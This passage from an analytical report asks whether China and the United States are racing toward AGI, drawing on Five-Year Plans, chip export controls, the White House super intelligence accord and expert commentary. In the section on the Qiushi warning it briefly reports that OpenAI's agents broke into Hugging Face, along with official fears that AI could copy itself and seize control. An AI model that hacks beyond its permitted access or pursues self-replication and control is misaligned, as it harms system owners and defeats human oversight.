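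## China: growth, limited chips and several routes to AGI

In March 2026 the Chinese government included AGI in its main economic plan, the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan is about 140 pages long, and only half a sentence is about AGI. It lists "exploring pathways towards AGI development" as one of many aims for AI, as translated by the newsletter AI Safety in China in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

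The newsletter describes the wording as deliberately cautious, because it implies neither an early date nor confidence in any single approach. The phrase therefore fits two parts of the definition of exploring, the lack of a deadline and of a fixed route. It doesn't indicate whether Beijing would accept second place, and most of the argument over whether China is racing is about that question.

### What half a sentence can show

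Five-Year Plans are among the most authoritative documents in Chinese politics. They affect budgets, regulation and officials' incentives for years, so a ministry or city that wants to pay for AGI research can now cite the national plan in support. But nobody can measure how well an official has explored pathways to AGI. The head of China's planning agency has cited a projection that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, so officials will probably put more effort into expanding those industries than into AGI research.

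The Plan calls for general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to develop in parallel. It also discusses robots at some length and names several other technologies, including AI agents and swarm intelligence, in which many AI systems work together. Much of this repeats the government's AI+ programme of August 2025, in places nearly word for word. The phrase about AGI is the most novel addition, so somebody probably included it deliberately, but it appears among plans for putting AI to use.

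An older plan looks more like a race. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. This goal was for AI in general, not AGI. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing's priorities at the time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving vehicles and factory automation. It spent about $300 million on an AI "megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small research projects. In 2026 the government named AGI but set no date or rank for it. The new Plan is also more practical than the one before it, which treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research.

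### General-purpose AI or AGI?

The Chinese term in the Plan, 通用人工智能, combines a word meaning "general" or "general-purpose" with the ordinary word for artificial intelligence. It can mean AGI, or it can mean AI that handles many tasks, as any modern chatbot does.

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had used the term 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The Believer argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI, because everyone was talking about AGI then. The Skeptic replies that party media usually explain a major announcement afterwards. A couple of months later, an article in the *People's Daily* explained this one by contrasting specialised AI with systems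 that can do several kinds of task. When the industry ministry made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, it grouped it with the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described included data centres with only 1,024 AI chips.

Officials still use 通用 in the modest sense of "general-purpose" rather than to mean AGI. In January 2026, eight government departments issued a plan for AI in manufacturing. They want three to five 通用大模型, or general-purpose large models, in deep industrial use by 2027, according to etnet's *工信部等八部門：推動3-5個通用大模型在製造業深度應用* (2026).

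The modest reading fits the 2023 statement better than the 2026 Plan. Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, and the Plan uses a separate phrase for them, so it would be odd for the Plan to call for exploring pathways toward them. In the Plan, 通用人工智能 probably means something more capable than today's systems. But a Chinese official can hope for such systems without believing that the first country to build one will dominate the rest, an idea that often accompanies the English term in Washington.

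### Slower growth and the AI+ programme

China's economic growth has slowed and its workforce is ageing, so the government wants more output from each worker and hopes AI will help. In August 2025 the State Council published AI+, a programme to spread AI through industry, logistics, medicine, education and public administration. The council wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026).

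Vedomosti also describes the 2030 goal as AI reaching 90 percent of economic *sectors*, which would be much easier to achieve if a sector counted once a few of its firms used AI. Both versions measure how widely people use AI, and a country could meet either without getting closer to AGI.

A programme like this favours cheap, reliable models suited to particular jobs, because those are what factory managers need. The January 2026 manufacturing plan accordingly promotes small models for specific industrial settings. If officials mainly want adoption, they have good reason to use scarce chips to run such models for many customers, and less reason to save the chips for one enormous training run. In the game-theoretic models, ordinary income from customers like these can make it worthwhile to hold back in the race to AGI.

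The industry ministry reported in December 2026 that more than 30 percent of large industrial firms were using AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (2026). That is a quick start for a manufacturing programme about a year old. But the figure doesn't show how much each firm uses AI, so a company that lets AI run a production line may count the same as one that uses it to answer customers' emails.

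A shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation, because the government also worries that AI will take too many jobs. The Plan returns to the subject repeatedly, proposing to monitor AI's effect on employment, retrain workers and help people find new jobs. Chen Deli, representing the AI company DeepSeek at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, warned that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years. AI might therefore replace workers much faster than they retire. The government has reason to spread AI for the sake of growth, but also to be wary of AGI arriving suddenly, which could threaten social stability.

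### Doing more with fewer chips

American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article in the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao*, names high-end training chips as one of the country's main bottlenecks. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, spoke about the same problem at a Beijing summit in January 2026. He considered China strong in electricity and infrastructure but short of chip-making capacity, especially lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

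One response is to make more chips. ChinaTalk puts the third round of China's national semiconductor fund at $47 billion, and China has promised in its manufacturing plan to support work on training chips. Another response is to look for methods that need less computing. Yang argues that the foreign blockade and huge domestic demand could free China from the Western habit of piling up computing and electricity, which he calls "brute-force aesthetics". He suggests China could then find an approach better suited to its own resources.

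Yang is partly presenting a necessity as an advantage. A chip shortage does encourage efficiency, but a country with plenty of chips can use the same efficient methods and keep its lead. Some alternatives to language models may also need a lot of computing, such as world models that learn from video and robots that learn from their own attempts. Some supporters of brain-inspired AI hope to match the brain's low energy use, but they have yet to build a system that rivals the best language models across a wide range of tasks. The shortage helps explain why other routes appeal to Chinese policymakers, but it is a weaker explanation of how those routes would succeed.

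Some also doubt that a lack of chips is what holds China back. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an estimate that the country added more than one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, the size of the largest American ones at the time. But owners spread the chips across many small clusters and left a lot of them underused. The Skeptic argues that if investors had expected AGI soon, someone would have gathered the chips in one place. The Believer answers that China would build big clusters if it could buy the best chips. Neither can show what China would do without export controls, because the controls are in force. Still, the scattered chips are good evidence that in 2024 no one with enough money was in a hurry to reach AGI.

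### Factories, data and robots

Yang thinks China's advantages lie mostly outside the laboratory. He lists the world's largest electric power industry, a complete range of manufacturing, several million factories where AI can be tested, vast amounts of data, and a state that can concentrate resources on long and risky research. In his view, users' needs can then determine how the technology develops.

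Robots draw on nearly all of these. The same industrial base can build them, buy them and generate data from their work, which the embodied loop needs for training. In 2025 more than 140 Chinese companies made complete humanoid robots and released over 330 products, a vice-minister of industry said in 聯合新聞網's *陸AI產業 規模逾1.2兆人民幣*. By December 2026 the number of models had passed 400, according to 24 Chasa. These counts don't show how many of the products are useful, and some products may duplicate others. To address duplication, the manufacturing plan calls on the authorities to steer companies in different directions and prevent wasteful competition.

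In early December 2026 the industry ministry announced that it would concentrate on key technologies such as high-performance chips and fundamental algorithms. It also planned to encourage research in promising fields, including brain-inspired AI and world models. Gan Xiaobin, a deputy director in the ministry's science and technology department, had already mentioned both fields in an August speech, where he also called manufacturing the "main battlefield", according to 金融界's *工信部甘小斌：加快智能芯片等关键核心技术攻关* (2026).

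Gan used 加快 ("speed up") for chips and 探索 ("explore") for brain-inspired AI and world models, and the December announcement made much the same distinction. The ministry is in a hurry over chips, where it knows what it lacks, and is more tentative about research whose results nobody can predict. Neither statement gave a date for AGI or presented these fields of research as the only ways to reach it.

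Some Chinese scholars would rather the state didn't choose a route. Chen Boliang and Li Minrong (2026), in the *People's Daily* article *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳*, want the market to play the decisive role in selecting technical routes. Companies left to themselves might prefer software, which earns money sooner, but local governments have already favoured robotics by paying for robot training centres.

### How scientists' ideas reach the leadership

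Chinese politicians, like those elsewhere, learn about AI mostly from other people. The Politburo holds study sessions where an expert lectures to the leaders. At the April 2025 session on AI, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture, and President Xi Jinping also spoke. Almost a year later, the Five-Year Plan's passages on safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely matched Xi's remarks, as AI Safety in China points out.

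Official accounts of these sessions focus on Xi's remarks and contain little about the lecture, so it is unclear which ideas came from Zheng or whether the scientist's advice became national policy. The wording that reappeared in the Plan also concerns risk, so it doesn't explain how AGI came to be included.

Other scientists have tried to influence the leadership through the press. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who runs the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was passing from weak to strong AI. He called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. Company founders have also had access to leaders, with mixed results. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, reportedly to discuss the government's annual work report. The report promoted AI+, wide use of large models,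 and AI phones and computers. ChinaTalk's Skeptic remarks that if Liang had hoped for a national push toward AGI, he did not get one.

The Plan of 2026 is unusually technical for a document of its type, so specialists very likely contributed to it. Its emphasis on embodied AI agrees with what Zhang Bo and other prominent Chinese researchers have argued for years. The government probably influences researchers too, because scientists who need grants learn to describe their work in terms that ministries like.

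Official support for new routes may still not produce much new research. Yang admits that China has specialised in "follower" innovation, improving methods that others invented. Yao told the January summit that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. They expect to master a method within months once someone has shown that it works, but far fewer of them want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where success is uncertain. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong recommends against spending huge sums on basic research. According to Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he believes China is better at taking a technology "from 1 to 10" than at inventing it.

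This complicates the prediction that a weaker competitor will try a different route from the leader. Chinese ministries roughly fit that prediction, but many researchers don't, perhaps because they can wait for an American laboratory to show what works and then do it more cheaply. The simple model leaves out this option. Waiting is worth less if the leader keeps its best methods secret, or if a short delay matters as much as supporters of the race argument think. The variety of routes in Chinese policy is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories do, and the strongest still spend much of their effort on large language models.

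### The case that China is not racing

ChinaTalk judged from the evidence available in early 2025 that the Skeptic had won the debate, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. When Chinese leaders discussed AI, they were more likely to mean industrial automation than a system that could think better than any human.

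Their spending followed the same pattern. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. Stargate, a private American data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing for AGI. The Bank of China's money was meant for chips and data, but also for robots, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and flying vehicles. A government sprinting toward AGI probably wouldn't divide its money this way.

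Beijing has also accepted delays that a government racing toward AGI would resent. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence before releasing it to the public. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of science policy, has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses his statement as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming the Americans. But diplomacy can't explain the licensing rules, which slowed China's own companies.

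Several Chinese thinkers defend the practical approach as the better strategy. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng compares the American pursuit of AGI to a quest for divine enlightenment and expects the investment bubble behind it to burst. He wants China to concentrate on useful applications and compete fiercely for market share, using cheap open models, subsidies and diplomatic pressure to win over foreign users. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, agrees that Beijing has so far been more pragmatic than Washington, but she calls Xi's belief in AI as a cure for the country's problems "no less messianic".

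Huang Ping's position is harder to classify. He thinks China should aim for approximate parity with the United States, keeping up in the most urgent areas without trying to crush its opponent. A government with that aim doesn't need to be first, so it isn't racing in the strict sense. But it would have to hurry if American laboratories suddenly pulled far ahead, even though its goal hadn't changed.

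### The case that it is racing, or soon will be

Many Chinese companies openly say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie of Zhipu has spoken of planning for AGI with the aim of leading the world, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

The Skeptic has less reason now than in early 2025 to answer that these companies lack the money to match their ambitions. At that time, none of the leading Chinese start-ups was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which has no outside investors. In September 2026, Zhipu raised $5 billion in a single round.

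The models have improved too. КМГ's *Китайската възможност 2.0*, from China's state broadcaster, quotes Bloomberg on the release of five Chinese models in eight weeks. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had more parameters than any earlier open model. State broadcasters tend to select praise, though, and a large number of parameters doesn't guarantee a capable model. Researchers at Chinese laboratories still think they trail the Americans by months or more, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). If the gap is only months, they have a realistic hope of catching up.

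The strongest sign from within the government came in September 2026, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article calling AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), which draws on Newsweek, reports that he was the first senior official to set out publicly the security risks of falling behind in AI. That same weekend, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* replied that his proposal had a hidden agenda aimed at China.

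A month earlier, an article in the *People's Daily* had used the language of a race more directly. Chen Boliang and Li Minrong wrote that AI is increasingly "winner takes all", and that moving one step too slowly can leave a country at a disadvantage, because users become locked into whichever ecosystem forms first. This argument resembles what Graylin calls a platform race, and it doesn't depend on AI improving itself. But Chen and Li are scholars at a provincial research centre, and the *People's Daily* prints many such essays.

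Chen Yixin's article matters more because of his office, but the threats he lists are mostly about control at home. He puts regime security first among six risks, fearing that hostile forces could use foreign AI models to spread harmful messages in China. The others include attacks on infrastructure, data theft by foreign spies, and limits on technology exports. A minister can believe all this and want China to have the strongest possible AI without seeing AGI as the end of a race. But the article suggests that at least one powerful official thinks coming second would be dangerous, and that belief could draw China into a race.

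The laboratories' ambitions may be more limited than they sound. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) gives his impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu Yongming of Alibaba fits that description. He defines AGI as AI with more than 80 percent of human capabilities, and he values it because wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AGI would create the largest industry on earth. Several companies could share that market.

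ChinaTalk wrote in 2025 that it might change its mind if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and changed their public tone. By the end of 2026 the tone had become more competitive and private investors were putting in more money, but no central AGI project was publicly known. On this evidence, some Chinese companies are racing toward AGI. Their government is competing hard in AI and worries about falling behind, but it hasn't made reaching AGI first the main purpose of its policy. That policy could change quickly if the government wants parity, as Huang advises.

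### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing AI development. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

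Part of the dispute is again about translation. The term in *Qiushi* was 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as an "intelligence burst". The usual Chinese for I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸. In *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang uses 爆发 for the rapid rise of deep learning. The *Qiushi* article may therefore have meant a sudden leap in AI's abilities, not necessarily AI that designs its own successors. But a threat to human survival is equally serious under either translation.

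The fear was not new in official circles. China's cyberspace regulator wrote in 2025 that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, which quoted AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of losing control of AI completely. Zhong reported that more and more people regarded the risk as real. He also blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety, so the story was useful to Beijing whether or not its leaders shared the fear.

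It is much less certain whether the November article signals a change of policy. *Qiushi* publishes more than one view of AI, though some readers may take the article as the journal's own. On the same day, it ran *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* by Zhou Guoping (2026), who regards AI as a machine and sees no clear sign that it will become conscious. Zhou shows none of the November article's alarm, but the two pieces don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious.

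When Xi does set a line, other official writers usually repeat it. On 17 July 2026 he told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily. Two days later 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) repeated the phrase in its title and added that steadiness without speed is stagnation, while speed without steadiness is reckless. Chen Boliang and Li Minrong made the same point in the *People's Daily* a month later, in almost the same words. If the leadership had adopted the warning about an intelligence explosion, speeches, newspapers and ministry plans should repeat it too. About two weeks after the article containing that warning appeared, the industry ministry announced its priorities for the AI+ programme, which were still better chips, better algorithms, and research on brain-inspired AI and world models.

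## The United States: staying ahead through private laboratories

American officials speak of an AI race far more openly than Chinese officials do, but they disagree about what winning means. Some want to reach AGI first, while others want the world to run on American chips and models. Either way, Washington has left a few companies to build frontier models, so the country has largely followed the technical route those companies prefer.

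### Money, chips and a few companies

In 2023, private investors put almost nine times as much money into AI in the United States as in China, which came second. That figure appears in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank associated with Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. According to the memo, a handful of large companies, such as Google and OpenAI, had in the previous five years produced most of the world's foundation models, the large models that others build on.

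Investors have since become more generous. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to more than $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

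Companies with this much money have good reason to scale up large models. Training a bigger model on more chips has been a fairly dependable way to turn money into progress, and few rivals can afford to copy it. Money gives them less of an advantage on a route that still lacks an important idea. The software loop suits these companies too, because they already own the chips it needs and can sell the coding tools that speed up their own research. In the earlier model of two routes, the stronger country also chose software.

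Federal policy favours the same route without naming it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends opening federal land to data centres, speeding up their permits and expanding the electricity grid. For robots, it recommends funding research through existing programmes and holding consultations about supply chains. It also prioritises research on "new and transformative paradigms", in case something supersedes today's language models, but specifies no amount of funding for this.

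Electricity is the weak point in the US strategy. China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022, roughly twice the American total, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project. Because the United States relies on ever larger data centres, it could have plenty of chips but struggle to power them.

Relying on a few companies is also risky because they could all be wrong about how to reach AGI. The government could fund other approaches, but it has mostly tried to remove obstacles to the one the companies have already chosen.

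### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The clearest official call for a race came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system. Companies would still do much of the work, but the government would set the goal.

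Winning the race means acquiring AGI, but the commission's definition makes it hard to tell when that has happened. The commission defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard long before the second, so two officials using the same definition might disagree about whether the race was over.

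The journalist Garrison Lovely objected the same day, in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, that the proposal rested on "threadbare evidence". The commission's own key findings partly support him. In them, the commission describes China as having "mixed success" in AI and the United States as ahead in computing and models. It mentions many Chinese efforts to build advanced models, both state-led and "ostensibly private", but no Chinese programme to reach AGI first. The commission argues more broadly that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. That is a reason to want AGI early if AGI is such a technology, which is the disputed point.

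The Special Competitive Studies Project went further two months later and called for several "moonshots" at once. It reasoned that the country could afford more than one because AGI depends less purely on hardware than the space race did. A general would lead the construction of a government AGI cluster on a military base near Washington. A steering committee modelled on the one that began wartime research in 1940 would report directly to the president, and the National Security Council would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems. Like the bomb programme of 1942, this plan combines racing with exploring, because the state would hurry toward AGI by several routes.

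The memo cites two Beijing institutes that openly aim to build AGI as evidence that China was better organised. One of them, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, emphasises cognitive science and neuroscience, and its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that scaling language models will lead to AGI. The institute's existence shows Chinese interest in AGI, but it is weaker evidence of a rival racing toward it by the same route as OpenAI.

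The memo also gives two accounts of what winning the race to AGI would bring. It promises American "dominance for the next century", which sounds like a decisive advantage, but it also compares AGI to electrification and digitisation. Several countries grew rich from electricity, and none gained a lead that ended the competition.

According to the memo, the United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme at the time. The administration that took office that month did not propose one in its main AI strategy.

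### Winning without AGI

That strategy, the Action Plan, has "Winning the Race" on its cover and never uses the term AGI. Its introduction describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. The Action Plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. But an ecosystem can always grow or shrink, so no single achievement like the Moon landing would end this race.

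The White House wanted the United States to have the most powerful AI systems in the world. But it identified slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main obstacle to AI's full potential, rather than a shortage of models. It proposed places where hospitals, farms and energy companies could try AI tools, and told agencies to give staff access to language models. Here the American plan resembles China's AI+ programme more than the talk of a race would suggest, although Beijing set adoption targets and Washington mostly offered encouragement.

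The plan calls for exporting complete packages of American hardware, models, applications and standards to allies. This fits David Sacks's view that winning means having most of the world use American technology. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

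Officials who think this way have no reason to organise policy around AGI. They still want faster progress at the frontier, so the plan helps laboratories that are trying to reach AGI. It also calls for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. A government could want these measures for ordinary commercial and military reasons.

### "Super intelligence" and the White House accord

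The language changed again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. He told technology executives the same day that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

If "super intelligence" is taken in the researchers' sense, that is a nearly perfect statement of the belief behind an AGI race. But under the president's own order, the term now means AI of any kind, including a chatbot that answers tax questions. The remark about second place suggests a contest with a permanent winner, though the new terminology doesn't specify what the winner would have built.

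At the same meeting Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. In one page, they commit themselves to four layers of checks:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking
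- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the auditors' reports

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but didn't sign. The text acknowledges that laws might eventually require the same steps. Basu describes the accord as self-regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks, who still advises the president, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

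The accord leaves companies in charge of both the speed and the safety of their development, but calls for them to let outsiders check the safety. It sets no target to race toward, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, so it is neither a racing programme nor a pacing one.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton said, "The risk of not being first is high," and argued that being first would help the country deal with risks, particularly those from adversaries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). His argument assumes that the leading country can control what it builds and will use some of its lead to work on safety, two of the weaker steps in the argument for racing. Clayton had already rejected a pause,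 pointing out that other countries would carry on.

Trump said he modelled the force on the Space Force, but it is much smaller than a branch of the military. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not function as an AI research laboratory. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that it will review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend better responses that use agencies' existing powers. A government in a hurry to build AGI would presumably also give the force a budget and chips.

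### How a race leads to export controls

If the first country to reach AGI gains lasting dominance, slowing a rival is as useful as speeding up. The obvious way to slow a rival is to restrict its access to chips, because large models need them and the United States and its allies hold near-monopolies on many steps in making them.

The RAND model of two countries gives a rough way to value export controls. Suppose both countries are equally likely to reach AGI first, and that first place is worth 100 and second place 20. If export controls raise the American chance from 50 to 70 percent, they are worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. They are still worthwhile if American companies lose the equivalent of 10 in sales and influence. But if second place is worth 60, the same controls are worth only 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the loss. So the more decisive a government thinks AGI will be, the greater the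 losses it should accept to keep chips from a rival.

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. Transformer traces the policy partly to fears about AGI. A commission chaired by Schmidt had called for tighter controls in 2021. Several officials who developed the policy had overlapped at a Georgetown think tank and in the White House science office, and one had earlier worked with an Oxford group that studied existential risk. After ChatGPT, senior officials adopted the ideas that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first to have it would dominate.

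These ideas can't be the only reason for the controls. Even a government with no interest in AGI might deny China chips to keep them out of Chinese weapons. The success of the controls has to be measured differently for each aim.

| Aim | What selling China advanced chips would do | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reach AGI first | Help the rival catch up | A wider gap between the best systems, including private ones |
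| Have the world use American technology | Win customers and weaken Chinese chipmakers | A larger American share of chips and models in use |
| Limit China's military power | Put better computing within its army's reach | Fewer advanced chips in military use |

Under Trump, the second aim has competed with the first. Anthropic favours tight controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called them "misguided", and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own. The Action Plan is meant to serve both aims by exporting American technology to allies and tightening enforcement against China, with checks on where chips are located and new controls on components of chipmaking machines.

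Beijing itself limits purchases of American chips, so letting American companies sell them would not guarantee the Chinese dependence that Sacks's argument relies on. The controls may have made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent, but China already wanted it and would have pursued some version of it anyway. Its government had pledged well over $100 billion to semiconductors since the mid-2010s, by estimates that the Special Competitive Studies Project cites, and it set a target for domestic phone chips in 2015.

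### Have the controls slowed China?

The best evidence that they have comes from China, where a Party magazine and a Tencent researcher have both named chips or chipmaking as a bottleneck. The commission found in 2024 that the United States and like-minded countries led in advanced semiconductors and that China was working aggressively to close the gap.

It is unclear how much of America's lead in compute comes from the controls. American companies had nine times as much private investment as Chinese ones, so they would probably have bought far more chips even without the controls. Many of China's chips also sat underused in 2024, which suggests that supply was not the only problem.

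The export controls also have gaps. The commission warned that Chinese users could access advanced computing through cloud services outside China. The White House has proposed location checks and closer monitoring, which make sense only if smugglers are diverting some chips.

Chinese models have continued to improve. In December 2024, more than two years after the controls began, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its V3 model, which reportedly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o. The controls did not stop China from building strong models, but they may still have had an effect. The gap between American and Chinese models might have been smaller without them, and a laboratory can train on chips it bought before a rule took effect.

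The controls probably reduced the computing power available in China, but their effect on the timing of Chinese models is unknown. The controls could matter more if AI comes to do most AI research, because automated researchers also need chips.

### Who gains from the race story

According to an article in Transformer, American companies spread the story of an AI race with China because it helped them. The writer based the article on a forthcoming paper co-written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, so the two are not independent evidence.

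Technology companies and their investors have invoked China when seeking government money or looser regulation. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The following year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned that restrictions on facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. A campaign site funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a 2024 California bill on safety testing, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the future Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

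Money and appointments also play a part. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional panel that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, which can't be true of private investment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Sacks, Krishnan and other officials came to the White House from the same circle of investors and companies.

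This is good evidence that companies used the story and profited from it, but weaker evidence that they caused the government to believe it. American alarm began with China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the race, with Anthropic using it to argue for export controls and Nvidia to argue against them. Some people who shaped Biden's policy worked at research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and, under a new name, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

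The obvious reply is that the rivalry is real, whoever benefits from describing it. China has strong laboratories and a government that wants to lead in AI. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it. One of them, from the investment firm Wedbush Securities, called it "an AI arms race", though an investment firm also has an interest in how the race is described.

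The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Transformer is most convincing when it disputes the claim that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. Evidence of rivalry in chips, weapons and markets does not establish that claim. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because believing in it could make it come true. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

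### Is the government racing, or are the companies?

Whether Washington itself is racing depends on its motive for helping these companies and holding back China.

Biden's chip policy came closest to a race for AGI. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that his administration's every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", and at least some officials believed that AGI would decide the competition with China. But the administration's policy toward China was more like a race than its policy toward American companies. It required companies to report safety information, and it neither set up an AGI programme nor took control of the laboratories.

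Trump has done more to free the companies but has been less consistent about why. He argues that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage. But KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Sacks backed the idea of slower development in September 2026, and told AI leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A government determined to reach AGI first would be very unlikely to let its contractors decide whether to slow down.

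On the evidence up to early October 2026, the United States is mainly hosting a race. Its laboratories are trying to build AGI, and the government removes obstacles for them to pursue a broader technological dominance that it has never defined precisely. Its talk of there being no second place brings it closer to racing than Beijing is. If Clayton's report, due around the beginning of February 2027, recommends that the state fund or direct the push to AGI itself, that would be a reason to change this judgement.

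## How to tell whether a government is racing

Whether a government is racing depends on its motive, which outsiders have to infer from what it says, what it pays for and what it gives up. Statements are the easiest evidence to collect, but on AGI they are the least reliable, because they can hide a real effort or suggest one that doesn't exist.

### Why words mislead in both directions

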